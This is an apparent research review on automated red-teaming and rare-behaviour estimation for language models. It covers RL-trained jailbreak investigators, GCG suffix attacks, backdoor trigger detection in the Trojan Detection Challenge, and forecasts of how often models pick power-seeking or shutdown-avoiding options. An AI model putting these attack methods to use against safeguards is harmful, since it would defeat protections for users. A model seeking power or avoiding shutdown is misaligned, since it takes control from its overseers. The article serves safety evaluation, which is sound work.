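where S is the judge's score, λ sets its weight, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and weakened models write y. A prompt earns more as the original model becomes more likely to write the harmful response, even before it ever does so. The version they used also samples a response from the original model and keeps the better of the two rewards.

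The first experiment trained a separate investigator for each of several requests about chemical weapons, explosives or drugs. The targets were gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, with Gemma tested both with and without written reasoning, for a total of twelve combinations of model and request. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all twelve. Its success rate for a single prompt and response ranged from 26% to 61% on gpt-oss-120b and from less than 1% to 50% on Gemma. Direct training and PRBO each succeeded in only one combination, at 16% and 10% respectively.

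Before this experiment, an investigator trained without reinforcement learning had made more than 5,000 attempts at each of these requests without success. By the 3/N rule, the average success rate of its prompts was below about 0.06%. That bound doesn't apply to an investigator trained with reinforcement learning, because it writes different prompts.

That screening also favoured the curriculum, because Burzyński and colleagues deliberately chose requests on which the untrained investigator always failed, and direct training started from that same investigator. On four other requests to gpt-oss-120b, chosen because they were hard for Gemma, direct training succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on three and never on the fourth. The curriculum reached 81% to 88% on the same three and 71% on the fourth. It was therefore more reliable across these four requests, but slightly less successful on the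 three where direct training worked.

When a single investigator was trained on eight requests at once, PRBO performed best. The table gives the average success rates on 39 requests not used in training.

| Target model | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

A likely reason is that, with a mixed set of requests, the investigator can learn on the easy ones first. In the single-request runs, PRBO investigators often kept refusing to write attack prompts, so their own safety training was part of the obstacle. Removing those refusals in advance led to some success in only one of three further runs.

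PRBO is also sensitive to its settings. Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 combinations on one request, and 15 of them never succeeded. The best, with λ = 1.1, succeeded 19.9% of the time, but raising λ to 1.3 cut this to 0.8%. The curriculum worked over a wider range of settings, although it failed in all three runs that used only two steps between the weakened and original models. PRBO might do better on single requests if it were tuned separately for each one, so the twelve wins don't prove that the curriculum is the stronger method.

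The judge, gpt-oss-120b, adds further uncertainty because it both scored the prompts during training and produced the final results. Other judge models agreed with one another and with gpt-oss-120b on 78% to 90% of verdicts, and tended to score gpt-oss-120b's responses lower than it did. Judging errors probably affect the exact success rates more than the comparison between methods.

### Should automated attack research be the minimum test?

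*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand an agent that designs attacks against it. It argues that defences need testing against attacks tailored to them, which researchers often skip because it takes skill and time, and that an agent makes this testing routine. Researchers are already applying the idea to attacks without access to weights. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, runs it on several models for a fixed time and keeps the changes that raise a score from three judges.

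The expense is modest for a company that trains models. The agents in *Claudini* ran on subscriptions priced at $20 to $200, and each run used five A100 graphics processors. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. Testing the results on a 70-billion-parameter model requires larger hardware, which could be a serious obstacle for a small university group. Burzyński and colleagues estimate that their training runs cost about $50 for one request and $200 for several.

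Reproducibility is a bigger problem. The two runs on the safeguard model produced very different algorithms, and the researchers set no limit on how much text an agent could write per experiment. Anyone who repeats the test with a newer agent may get a different result. The algorithms are much easier to reproduce than the search that found them, so a tester should publish the code, the number of versions tried and any human interventions. Others can then run the same algorithms on the next defence, alongside a new search.

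Publishing the code also helps attackers. *Claudini* released all the algorithms it discovered. They need gradients, so the direct risk is to models with public weights, although suffixes found on those models sometimes work on closed models too. If the algorithms were withheld, defenders would have to test their work against weaker attacks, while a capable attacker could still repeat the agent's search for the price of a subscription and some rented hardware.

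The results also become outdated quickly. Surviving the test shows only that a defence withstood the agents available that month, working from the library they started with. *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. A tester can make a pass more informative by checking that the same agent breaks an undefended version of the model, but will still need to repeat the test as agents improve.

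The proposal is sound as a minimum, because if a two-day automated search breaks a defence, an attacker could run that search too. But it isn't enough on its own. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommends searches that work directly on text. In its competition, more than 500 human participants found successful attacks in every scenario tested, including 265 against Spotlighting.

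## Does a successful search show that the behaviour was already in the model?

A search that makes a model write a threat doesn't show that the model was inclined to make threats if the same search could also have made it write a weather report or ten random words. Better optimisers make this problem worse because they can elicit more outputs of every kind.

### How much an optimised input can force

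Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how many outputs they could get from a model by adding a few well-chosen tokens. They took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, picked a target next token, and searched for a short prompt that would make the target the most likely continuation when placed before the passage. They tested Llama-7B and two Falcon models, using GCG for prompts of four to ten tokens and a simpler greedy method for shorter ones.

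When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time with a prompt of at most ten tokens. Models are trained to predict these tokens and probably ranked many of them highly already, so the high success rate is not very surprising. In a harder test, Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the model's ranking, from the most likely token to the least likely. On Falcon-7B, they reached 46% of these targets. For the targets they reached, the number of prompt tokens needed hardly depended on the target's rank, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

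A search can therefore elicit an output even when its starting probability is very low. The other 54% may be impossible to elicit with ten tokens, or GCG may have missed the prompts that work.

Whole sentences are harder to force than single tokens. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) gave GCG 1,000 steps to find a 20-token prompt that made a model write a chosen text exactly. They drew 200 texts from each of four sources.

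| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Business emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Harmful strings (last column) were the easiest to force on every model, although safety training is supposed to make them the hardest. Someone who tested only harmful strings could report that Llama-2-7B writes 55% of them on demand. But the same search made the model write 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, and nobody would call that a hidden tendency to write those sentences.

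The differences between columns may have little to do with harm. The harmful strings and Wikipedia sentences were, on average, more predictable to the models than the headlines and emails. Success also fell with length. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 91% of texts with up to ten tokens but on fewer than 20% of those with more than 22. GCG succeeded on strings of random tokens less than 3% of the time.

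If the searcher can set the input vectors directly, in theory no output is out of reach. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for the standard transformer design, and the core of the argument is short. Each part of the network normalises its input x, applies a function f to the result, and adds the original input back:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is the normalisation. Normalised vectors can't exceed a fixed size, so f(LN(x)) can't exceed some size M, however large x is. Producing a chosen output y requires an x that satisfies

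x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side is always within distance M of y, and it varies continuously with x. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself, so some x within distance M of y solves the equation. Training changes f, but the argument works for any continuous f, so safety training cannot make an output unreachable in this sense.

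Jiang and Haghtalab used this to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. They fed in suitable vectors and read the sentence off the model's last layer. The proof doesn't cover text prompting, where the input vectors come from a finite set and the model continues from its own earlier words. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that a function that returns its input unchanged can produce every output. The existence of an input that produces a given output is therefore no evidence of what a model has learned or tends to do.

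### Planted triggers that nobody found

A search can also produce a behaviour that is already in the model, but with a different input from the one that normally triggers it. The clearest evidence comes from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers trained two Pythia models to write one of 100 malicious strings, such as a harmful computer command, in response to particular trigger sentences, with ten triggers for each string. Contestants received the weights of the altered and original models, all 100 strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings.

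The organisers scored entries on forcing and recall. The forcing score measured how closely the model's output matched the malicious string when the model was given a submitted trigger. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the real ones. Both scores used BLEU, which measures how many runs of words two texts share.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that their team won on the smaller model and came second on the larger one. Their version of GCG forced every string on their own computers, but their official forcing scores were 97% and 98%. They attribute the difference to rounding errors that depend on how many inputs the software processes at once. No team's recall exceeded 17%.

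Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare the winning entry with standard methods on the smaller model. The publicly available GCG code had a forcing score of 0.068 and a recall of 0.109, while the winning team's version reached 0.987 and 0.167, improving forcing far more than recall. A recall of 0.167 doesn't mean that the team found one trigger in six, because short sentences share some words by chance, and submitting random sentences similar to the known triggers would have given a recall of 0.14 to 0.17. In a later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) puts the recall from random sentences at 0.14 and warns that both scores depend on the competition's rules.

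The optimisers found many inputs that produced the planted strings, but almost none of these inputs were the planted triggers. An investigator who treated such an input as the cause of the behaviour would nearly always be wrong. Straznickas and colleagues found one reason when they started GCG from the real triggers on the smaller model. Only about a third of the triggers were local optima, where GCG could find no better input nearby. GCG moved away from the rest, to inputs that made the malicious string more likely. A search that keeps lowering the loss will therefore usually move off the real trigger even if it reaches it.

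The planting left some traces. Straznickas and colleagues found an input that forced a given string much faster when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated string, sometimes in only one to three steps, than when they started from random tokens. But the high forcing scores alone are weak evidence of planting, because a good optimiser might have forced many of the same strings from the original Pythia. Running the same searches on that model would show how much of the 98% was due to the planting.

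### What a short input can contain

One way to tell whether an output came from the model or from the input is to calculate how much information the input could hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so fifteen tokens can carry up to 234 bits, while specifying any ten-token target takes 156. *Claudini*'s random-token benchmark uses these lengths, so the input has room for the whole target and the copying shortcut works. Success on this benchmark therefore requires only that the model can copy.

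When the input is shorter than the output, there are fewer possible inputs than outputs. Under greedy decoding, each input leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are about V^k inputs of up to k tokens, but V^m possible outputs of m tokens, so the share of outputs that any input can reach is at most about

V^k / V^m = V^(k−m).

With nine tokens of input, even a perfect optimiser could make the model produce at most one in 50,000 of all ten-token strings. If a short input produces a particular long text, the model must already have favoured that text in some way.

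Suppose a 20-token suffix gets a model to write a correct 500-token explanation of a dangerous process. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the suffix holds at most 312 bits, while writing out 500 arbitrary tokens would take 7,800. The explanation contains much less information than that because English is predictable, but even at two bits per token it would contain 1,000 bits, so most of the content must have come from the model.

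Often a simpler reason to credit the model is that the searcher didn't know the answer. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the agreeable opening GCG normally targets contains nothing new to the attacker. A search can't put information into the prompt that it wasn't given, so in such a case the knowledge belongs to the model. The search has shown only that some input can switch off the refusal, not whether the model would ever offer this knowledge without such an input.

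What a search targets affects whether its success shows that the behaviour was already in the model. Cherepanova and Zou tested Llama-2-7B and a version that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They used GCG to search for prompts that would make each model output 60 factual sentences about the books word for word, and succeeded on 66% with the original model and 36% with the retrained one. But a 20-token prompt can carry up to 299 bits with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so some of the facts may have come from the prompts rather than the model.

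In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used prompts that only forced the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, which contained no information about the answer. They got 57% of the correct answers from the original model and 50% from the retrained one. This is much better evidence that the retrained model still knew the books, because the prompts couldn't have supplied the answers.

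The information argument is much weaker when the answer is short. A question with four options takes only two bits to answer, and a search that tries ten inputs and keeps any that gives the right answer will succeed 94% of the time even if the model guesses at random. In general, picking the best of N inputs adds at most log₂ N bits, or about 13 for 10,000 inputs. That is negligible compared with the information in a 500-token explanation, but it matters for a short test. A model that guesses afresh on each of 10,000 tries has a better than 90% chance of answering six four-option questions correctly in at least one try. A correct short answer is good evidence of knowledge only if the search never used the answer to choose its input.

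The argument also works better for knowledge than for tendencies. A short prompt that produces a long response shows that the model can do something, but not that it is inclined to. For example, a three-word request to be rude can produce a page of insults. The page contains far more information than the request, but the model wrote it because someone asked. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a very long output although the model need not have memorised the list.

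*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measures how close a behaviour is to what a model already does. It trains a few input vectors, called a soft prompt, to make the model do a task, and counts how many vectors the model needs to reach a set level of performance. Fewer vectors mean the behaviour is closer. The vectors have to work across a whole set of examples. Without that requirement, a low count would mean little, because Kuratov and colleagues stored more than 1,500 tokens of a particular text in a single vector.

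### Memorisation as a shorter prompt

Schwarzschild and colleagues use the length of the input to define when a model has memorised a text. Let y be the text and x* the shortest prompt that makes the model M write it exactly under greedy decoding. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where |·| is the length in tokens. In their experiments, a text from the training data counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1, so that the prompt is shorter than the text. By the same standard, a 20-token suffix that forces a 15-token threat has a ratio of 0.75 and is no evidence that the threat was stored in the model.

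The search for the shortest prompt starts by running GCG with five tokens. If GCG succeeds, the next run uses one token fewer, and if it fails, the next run uses five more. The tests used Pythia models, whose training data is public. Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations and some sentences from Wikipedia. It had memorised none of 100 random strings and no sentences from news articles published after its training.

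The result for random strings was almost guaranteed. By the counting argument above, only about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, so the chance of finding even one among 100 was at most about 0.2%. The news articles are a better test because English sentences are much more predictable than random tokens, so counting alone doesn't rule out a shorter prompt. The search found no shorter prompts for them, although Schwarzschild and colleagues say that GCG can force any output if the prompt is long enough. Prompt length therefore distinguished familiar texts from unfamiliar ones, which success in forcing the output could not do alone.

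This test can detect knowledge that a model no longer shows. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on facts about invented authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of the second training, the model could no longer give any of the forgotten answers word for word when asked, but short optimised prompts could still produce a considerable share of them. They also instructed Llama-2-7B-Chat not to give famous quotations. The model refused when asked in plain words, but forcing one of the quotations took nearly the same number of optimised tokens with the instruction as without it.

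A failed compression test is much less informative than a successful one. GCG may miss the shortest prompt, which can only make the measured ratio too low, so the quotations that failed may be memorised too. Random search gave slightly lower ratios than GCG but the same pattern across the four kinds of text, so the pattern doesn't seem to be specific to GCG.

### What one success in a simple search estimates

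Although a random search is usually weaker than a guided one, its successes are easier to interpret. Suppose a program misspells a harmful request at random 10,000 times, sends each version once, and gets one harmful answer. The best estimate of the success rate is 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from the rate at which even one success would be unlikely to the rate at which only one would be:

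1 − (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 2.5 in a million,

(1 − p)^10,000 + 10,000p(1 − p)^9,999 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 5.6 in 10,000.

The upper limit is more than 200 times the lower one, so a single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the program stops at its first success, and that success comes on try 10,000, the upper limit falls only to 3.7 in 10,000. Ten successes in 100,000 tries would narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 1.8 in 10,000.

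A random search also adds almost no information. The search program contains no information about the answer, and picking one success from 10,000 tries adds at most about 13 bits. If the answer is long and correct, its content came from the model, which produced it in response to a garbled version of a plain request.

A guided search doesn't provide an estimate of how often random suffixes succeed, because its tries aren't independent. Its failures don't put an upper bound on that rate for the same reason. The suffix it finds might be one of billions that work or almost the only one. If suffixes are 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, finding one that always works shows only that a suffix drawn uniformly at random would succeed with probability at least 50,000^(−20), or about 1 in 10^94.

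Testing small changes to a successful input gives some idea of how rare such inputs are. When Cherepanova and Zou changed or removed one token in prompts that had worked, more than 70% stopped working. With two or more changes, over 90% failed. Most of these prompts were therefore isolated, and a searcher who came close to one would usually still have failed.

Even a well-estimated rate applies only to the inputs that the program generates. Few users write in randomly scrambled text. If one message in a million is a scrambled harmful request, and one in 10,000 of those gets a harmful answer, scrambled requests produce one harmful answer per ten billion messages. That figure doesn't cover harmful answers to other messages, so estimating how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use requires inputs that resemble ordinary use.

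### Controls that support a stronger claim

To claim that a search has revealed a tendency, a tester has to show that the search wouldn't have succeeded equally well without one. Let s₁ be the probability that the search succeeds on a model with the tendency, and s₀ the probability that it succeeds on a model without it. A success multiplies the odds that the model has the tendency by

s₁ / s₀.

The search that succeeds most often isn't necessarily the best one for testing whether a model already had a harmful tendency. If an optimiser forces 98% of target strings from models both with and without the tendency, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a success is no evidence. If a weaker optimiser succeeds on 30% of models with the tendency and 1% of those without it, a success multiplies the odds that the model has the tendency by 30.

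The easiest control is to run the same search on harmless or random targets of the same length. If harmful strings succeed about as often as harmless ones, the result suggests that safety training has little effect on inputs found this way, but not that harmful text is especially easy to elicit. Cherepanova and Zou reach roughly that conclusion about safety training from their own results, though their comparison would be stronger if they had matched the strings for length and predictability. On Llama-2-7B, the success rates for harmful strings and Wikipedia sentences differed by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points for 200 strings of each kind. A test with 20 of each could not have reliably detected a difference that large.

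The control on random targets needs the same optimiser and budget as the main test. Cherepanova and Zou's GCG runs almost never got a model to output random strings, but the best algorithm in *Claudini* brought the loss on random tokens close to zero on some models. A low success rate on random targets in one study therefore can't serve as the control for a stronger search in another.

A model without the suspected behaviour is a more direct control, because the tester can use exactly the same targets. It could be the model before a suspicious round of training, or a copy trained on the same data with the relevant examples removed. Prasanna and colleagues used a model with no planted behaviour as a control and found that their method produced false signs of two of the 14 behaviours.

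The control model has to lack the behaviour, which is hard to guarantee. If the Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter had forgotten the books, the success rates of 66% and 36% would give a ratio of 1.8. A successful search would then raise a 50% chance that the behaviour was already in the model to about 65%. But Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the retrained model could still answer questions about the books in Russian. Some of the 36% may therefore reflect knowledge of the books, and a model that had never seen them might have had a lower rate.

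Limiting the search to natural language reduces how much information the input can carry, because natural text is more predictable. By Cherepanova and Zou's measurements with Llama-2-7B, 20 tokens of a natural prompt hold roughly 120 bits, compared with up to 299 for arbitrary tokens. The limit also brings the inputs closer to what a user might write. Testers usually enforce it by penalising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but optimisers can also exploit this measure. Straznickas and colleagues found that their optimised prompts read less naturally than ordinary text with the same perplexity, so a person should read the prompts too.

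Readable prompts can still tell the model what to output. Straznickas and colleagues made forcing much easier by telling the model, in the prompt, which words to begin with. A tester should check whether the prompt contains the target text or asks for the behaviour in plain words. If it does, the result shows that the model follows instructions to misbehave, which may be a serious safety problem but is different from misbehaving without being asked.

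Finally, the tester can paraphrase a successful prompt many times and report how often the new versions work. A prompt that fails when one comma moves depends on a particular string of tokens. Removing the punctuation disabled 97% of the gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou tested. If most paraphrases succeed, the model is responding to what the prompt means, and people are more likely to come across the behaviour without an optimiser. But an instruction to repeat a sentence also still works when paraphrased, so this check gives evidence about a tendency only when the prompt neither contains the behaviour nor asks for it.

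## How likely is the behaviour when nobody is searching for it?

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every million responses it gives to ordinary users. A test of 1,000 messages would miss this 99.9% of the time, and a tester would need three million responses for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Measuring the rate takes far more. If μ is the true rate, a direct estimate from N responses has a standard error, as a fraction of μ, of about

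1/√(Nμ).

An error of 10% therefore requires Nμ = 100, or 100 million responses at this rate. Judging them is also difficult, because a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

A rate of one in a million could mean that every message has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, or that one message in a million produces it every time. The tester is looking for a rare response in the first case and a rare message in the second. Researchers have tried extrapolating from common messages to rare ones, sampling from a model altered to misbehave more often, and searching for realistic messages that elicit the behaviour.

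### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test can provide information about a behaviour that never appeared in it, because some queries came closer than others to producing that behaviour. Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test, then use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries from the same source.

They give each query the score

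ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. An elicitation probability of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.2, and 0.5 gives 0.37. A higher p always gives a higher ψ, but ψ has no upper limit, so extrapolating it can't produce a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

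log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds, so that S(ψₙ) = 1/n. Then

−log n = aψₙ + b, which gives ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

If pₙ is the elicitation probability with this score, the definition of ψ gives −log pₙ = e^(−ψₙ), and therefore

−log pₙ = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a) = C · n^(−k),

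with C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a. This is a power law, like the one for best-of-N rates, but it describes the single riskiest query instead of the share of goals achieved.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability p of 0.0001, so −log p is 9.21, and the fitted exponent is −0.2. Increasing the number of queries to 100,000 multiplies −log p by 100^(−0.2) = 0.40, which gives 3.67. The riskiest query should then have an elicitation probability of e^(−3.67) = 0.026, which means it produces the behaviour about once in 40 tries. This forecast is sensitive to the exponent, since −0.1 would give a probability of 0.003 and −0.3 would give 0.10.

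The same curve gives an estimate of the average rate. Let u be a query's rank from the top, as a share of all queries. If the power law holds throughout, C is 36.7 in this example, and the average elicitation probability is

∫₀¹ exp(−36.7 · u^0.2) du ≈ 120/36.7⁵ ≈ 1.8 in a million.

About 95% of this average comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries includes about one of those. If the model answers 100,000 queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 17%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this chance, but they use the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the fitted line only for the riskiest ones.

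The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of record floods and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, log S falls in a straight line at the top end. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, treating extra queries like extra steps of optimisation. The analogy is loose, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

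They tested it on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the team removed queries that contained the answer. The forecasts used up to 1,000 of these queries. In most experiments p was the probability that the target model would write one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model without sampling. The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it depends mostly on typical queries rather than the riskiest ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

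| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of those misses were probably on very small probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests with 100 queries to 1.3 in tests with 1,000.

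The probability of one fixed sentence doesn't count other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because these probabilities were larger. When the highest probability for any query was below one half in the test but above it in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

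They also tested queries that didn't come from an attacker, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, each describing an assistant for some line of work, and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many system prompts would lead it to choose the bad option had an average error of 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

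The forecasts in these experiments covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but from a test of 1,000 queries that means extending a line through ten points by a factor of a million or more, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

For a fixed input, a tester can make rare responses common by changing the model, then correct for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(y) be the probability that the target model writes the response y, and q(y) the probability that an altered model, the proposal, writes it. The tester samples N responses from the proposal and computes

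μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ B(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where B is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and μ is now the elicitation probability of this one input. If the proposal writes a response 1,000 times as often as the target would, that response counts for a thousandth.

The estimate is correct on average because the q's cancel:

Σ q(y) · B(y) · p(y)/q(y) = Σ B(y) · p(y) = μ.

This works only if the proposal can write every harmful response that the target can. Even then, the estimate is correct only on average over many runs, and a single run can be far off. Suppose the target writes a harmful story with probability 0.8 in a million and a harmful list with probability 0.2 in a million, so the true rate is one in a million. The proposal writes the list half the time but the story only once in 10,000 samples. A run of 1,000 samples will contain about 500 lists, which together contribute the correct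 0.2 in a million to the estimate. About 90% of runs contain no story, so their estimate is about a fifth of the true rate. In most of the others, a single story adds 8 in a million, which makes the estimate about eight times too high. A few repeat runs will usually give nearly the same low estimate, so it will look precise even though it is wrong.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

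Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful, and D measures how far its mix of harmful responses differs from the target's. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 6,400. Raising r would hardly help, because the error comes from how rarely the proposal produces the story.

The method trains the proposal by adjusting the target model's weights in small steps. At each step, the proposal writes 128 responses. Training then raises a stand-in score, such as the average probability of a word that the event requires, minus a penalty for every token at which the proposal departs from the original model. The penalty grows if a few responses start to dominate the weighted average. After 300 steps, the tester samples new responses from the finished proposal and reweights them.

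The stand-in score doesn't have to match the event exactly. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, a score for issuing the delete command is enough, because the final count ignores deletions that fail. A score that is too broad only wastes samples, but one that misses some routes to the event is more dangerous, because neither the penalty nor the observed weights can reveal harmful responses that never appear. This approach also needs no harmful examples to start from, unlike that of Angell and colleagues, who built their proposals by steering a model's internal activations. Yang and colleagues report that the steering method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for harmful responses with probabilities around one in 10,000.

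Checking an estimate of one in a billion by direct sampling would take about 100 billion responses. Yang and colleagues therefore mostly used the appearance of a chosen token in a short text, a harmless event whose rate can be calculated another way. Adding up the model's probability for that token at each position, stopping if the token appears, gives an accurate reference even when it never does.

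For tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Direct sampling needed about 92 million samples, and about 950 times as much compute even when the method's total includes training the proposal. On ten-token texts from the larger Gemma-2, the method needed about 1,400 samples and direct sampling about 135 million.

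The savings shrank for more complicated events. For an event in which three given words had to appear in any order, with a probability of about 4 in a million, the method needed 4,096 samples instead of about 805,000, but reduced compute only 11-fold once training was included. For a similar event with a probability of 0.7%, the method used about 146 times as much compute as direct sampling.

These results show that importance sampling can measure very rare outputs of small models when the tester knows which words to look for. A harmful answer can take many more forms than a chosen word, and for a one-in-a-billion answer the tester would have no reference value to check whether the estimate had missed some of them. The estimate also covers only one input. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities that their extrapolation needs.

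A tester who wants an example to study, more than a rate, can skip the training and change how the model samples. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes "model diff amplification", which compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference. In terms of probabilities, each token's new weight is

p_after · (p_after/p_before)^α,

where α sets the strength. If training raised a token's probability from one in 10 million to one in 100,000, then with α = 1 its weight becomes about one in 1,000. This brings out behaviour that the training introduced, but makes behaviour that the training suppressed even rarer. Other samplers mix in the probabilities the model would give if told to misbehave.

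The rate at which such a sampler produces the behaviour doesn't measure the original model's rate. The tester could reweight the responses as above, but the ratios multiply over every token, so a few long responses can dominate the estimate. To keep the text natural, some samplers also exclude tokens to which the original model assigns very low probability. These samplers can't produce some responses that the original model can, so the reweighted estimate will be too low if any of those responses are harmful.

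### Searching among realistic prompts

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searches for rare inputs while trying to keep them realistic. Its paper *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) introduced the propensity bound, which combines importance sampling with an inequality. Burzyński and colleagues later compared the bound with their curriculum.

Let S(x, y) score how fully a response y to the prompt x shows the behaviour, from −100 for not at all to 0 for completely. Define

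V(x) = average of e^(λS(x, y)) over the target model's responses,

where λ sets the weight of the score. A complete success contributes 1, and with λ near 1 a complete failure contributes practically nothing. If every response is one or the other, V(x) is the elicitation probability. Sampling from a weakened model q instead, and reweighting as before, gives

log V(x) = log E_q[e^(λS(x, y)) · p(y | x)/q(y | x)],

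where E_q is the average over q's responses. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 0.01, for instance, these are −0.68 and −2.30. Therefore

log V(x) ≥ E_q[λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].

The right-hand side is the propensity bound, and a search can estimate it from a single response by the weakened model.

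This lets a search improve the bound even while the target refuses every time. The weakened model readily writes a harmful response, and the target's probability of writing that response can be calculated without waiting for the target to write it. If a rewording makes the target 1,000 times as likely to write it and q stays the same, the bound rises by log 1,000 = 6.9.

Missing some routes to the behaviour can ruin an importance sampling estimate, but it can only lower this bound, so the bound remains valid. It can still be far below the true probability. If the weakened model's harmful responses differ from the target's by an average of 0.1 in log-probability per token, a 200-token response lowers the bound by 20 in log-probability, which is a factor of nearly 500 million in probability. The bound is useful for comparing prompts, but it is a poor estimate of how often any of them elicits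 the behaviour.

Burzyński and colleagues' version, which keeps the better of two rewards, one from each model, needs a small correction. If A and B are the two weighted scores, then

log((A + B)/2) ≥ max(log A, log B) − log 2,

so taking the larger reward and subtracting log 2 still gives a lower bound. This version keeps working once the target starts to misbehave by itself.

Partial successes complicate the interpretation because they also receive some credit in V(x). In one single-request experiment on gpt-oss-120b, prompts trained with the bound drew responses that met at least one of six criteria 97.8% of the time, but almost never all six. A search can therefore raise the bound by making the model show a behaviour either more often or more fully.

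Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on a mathematics education site, reports that the agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

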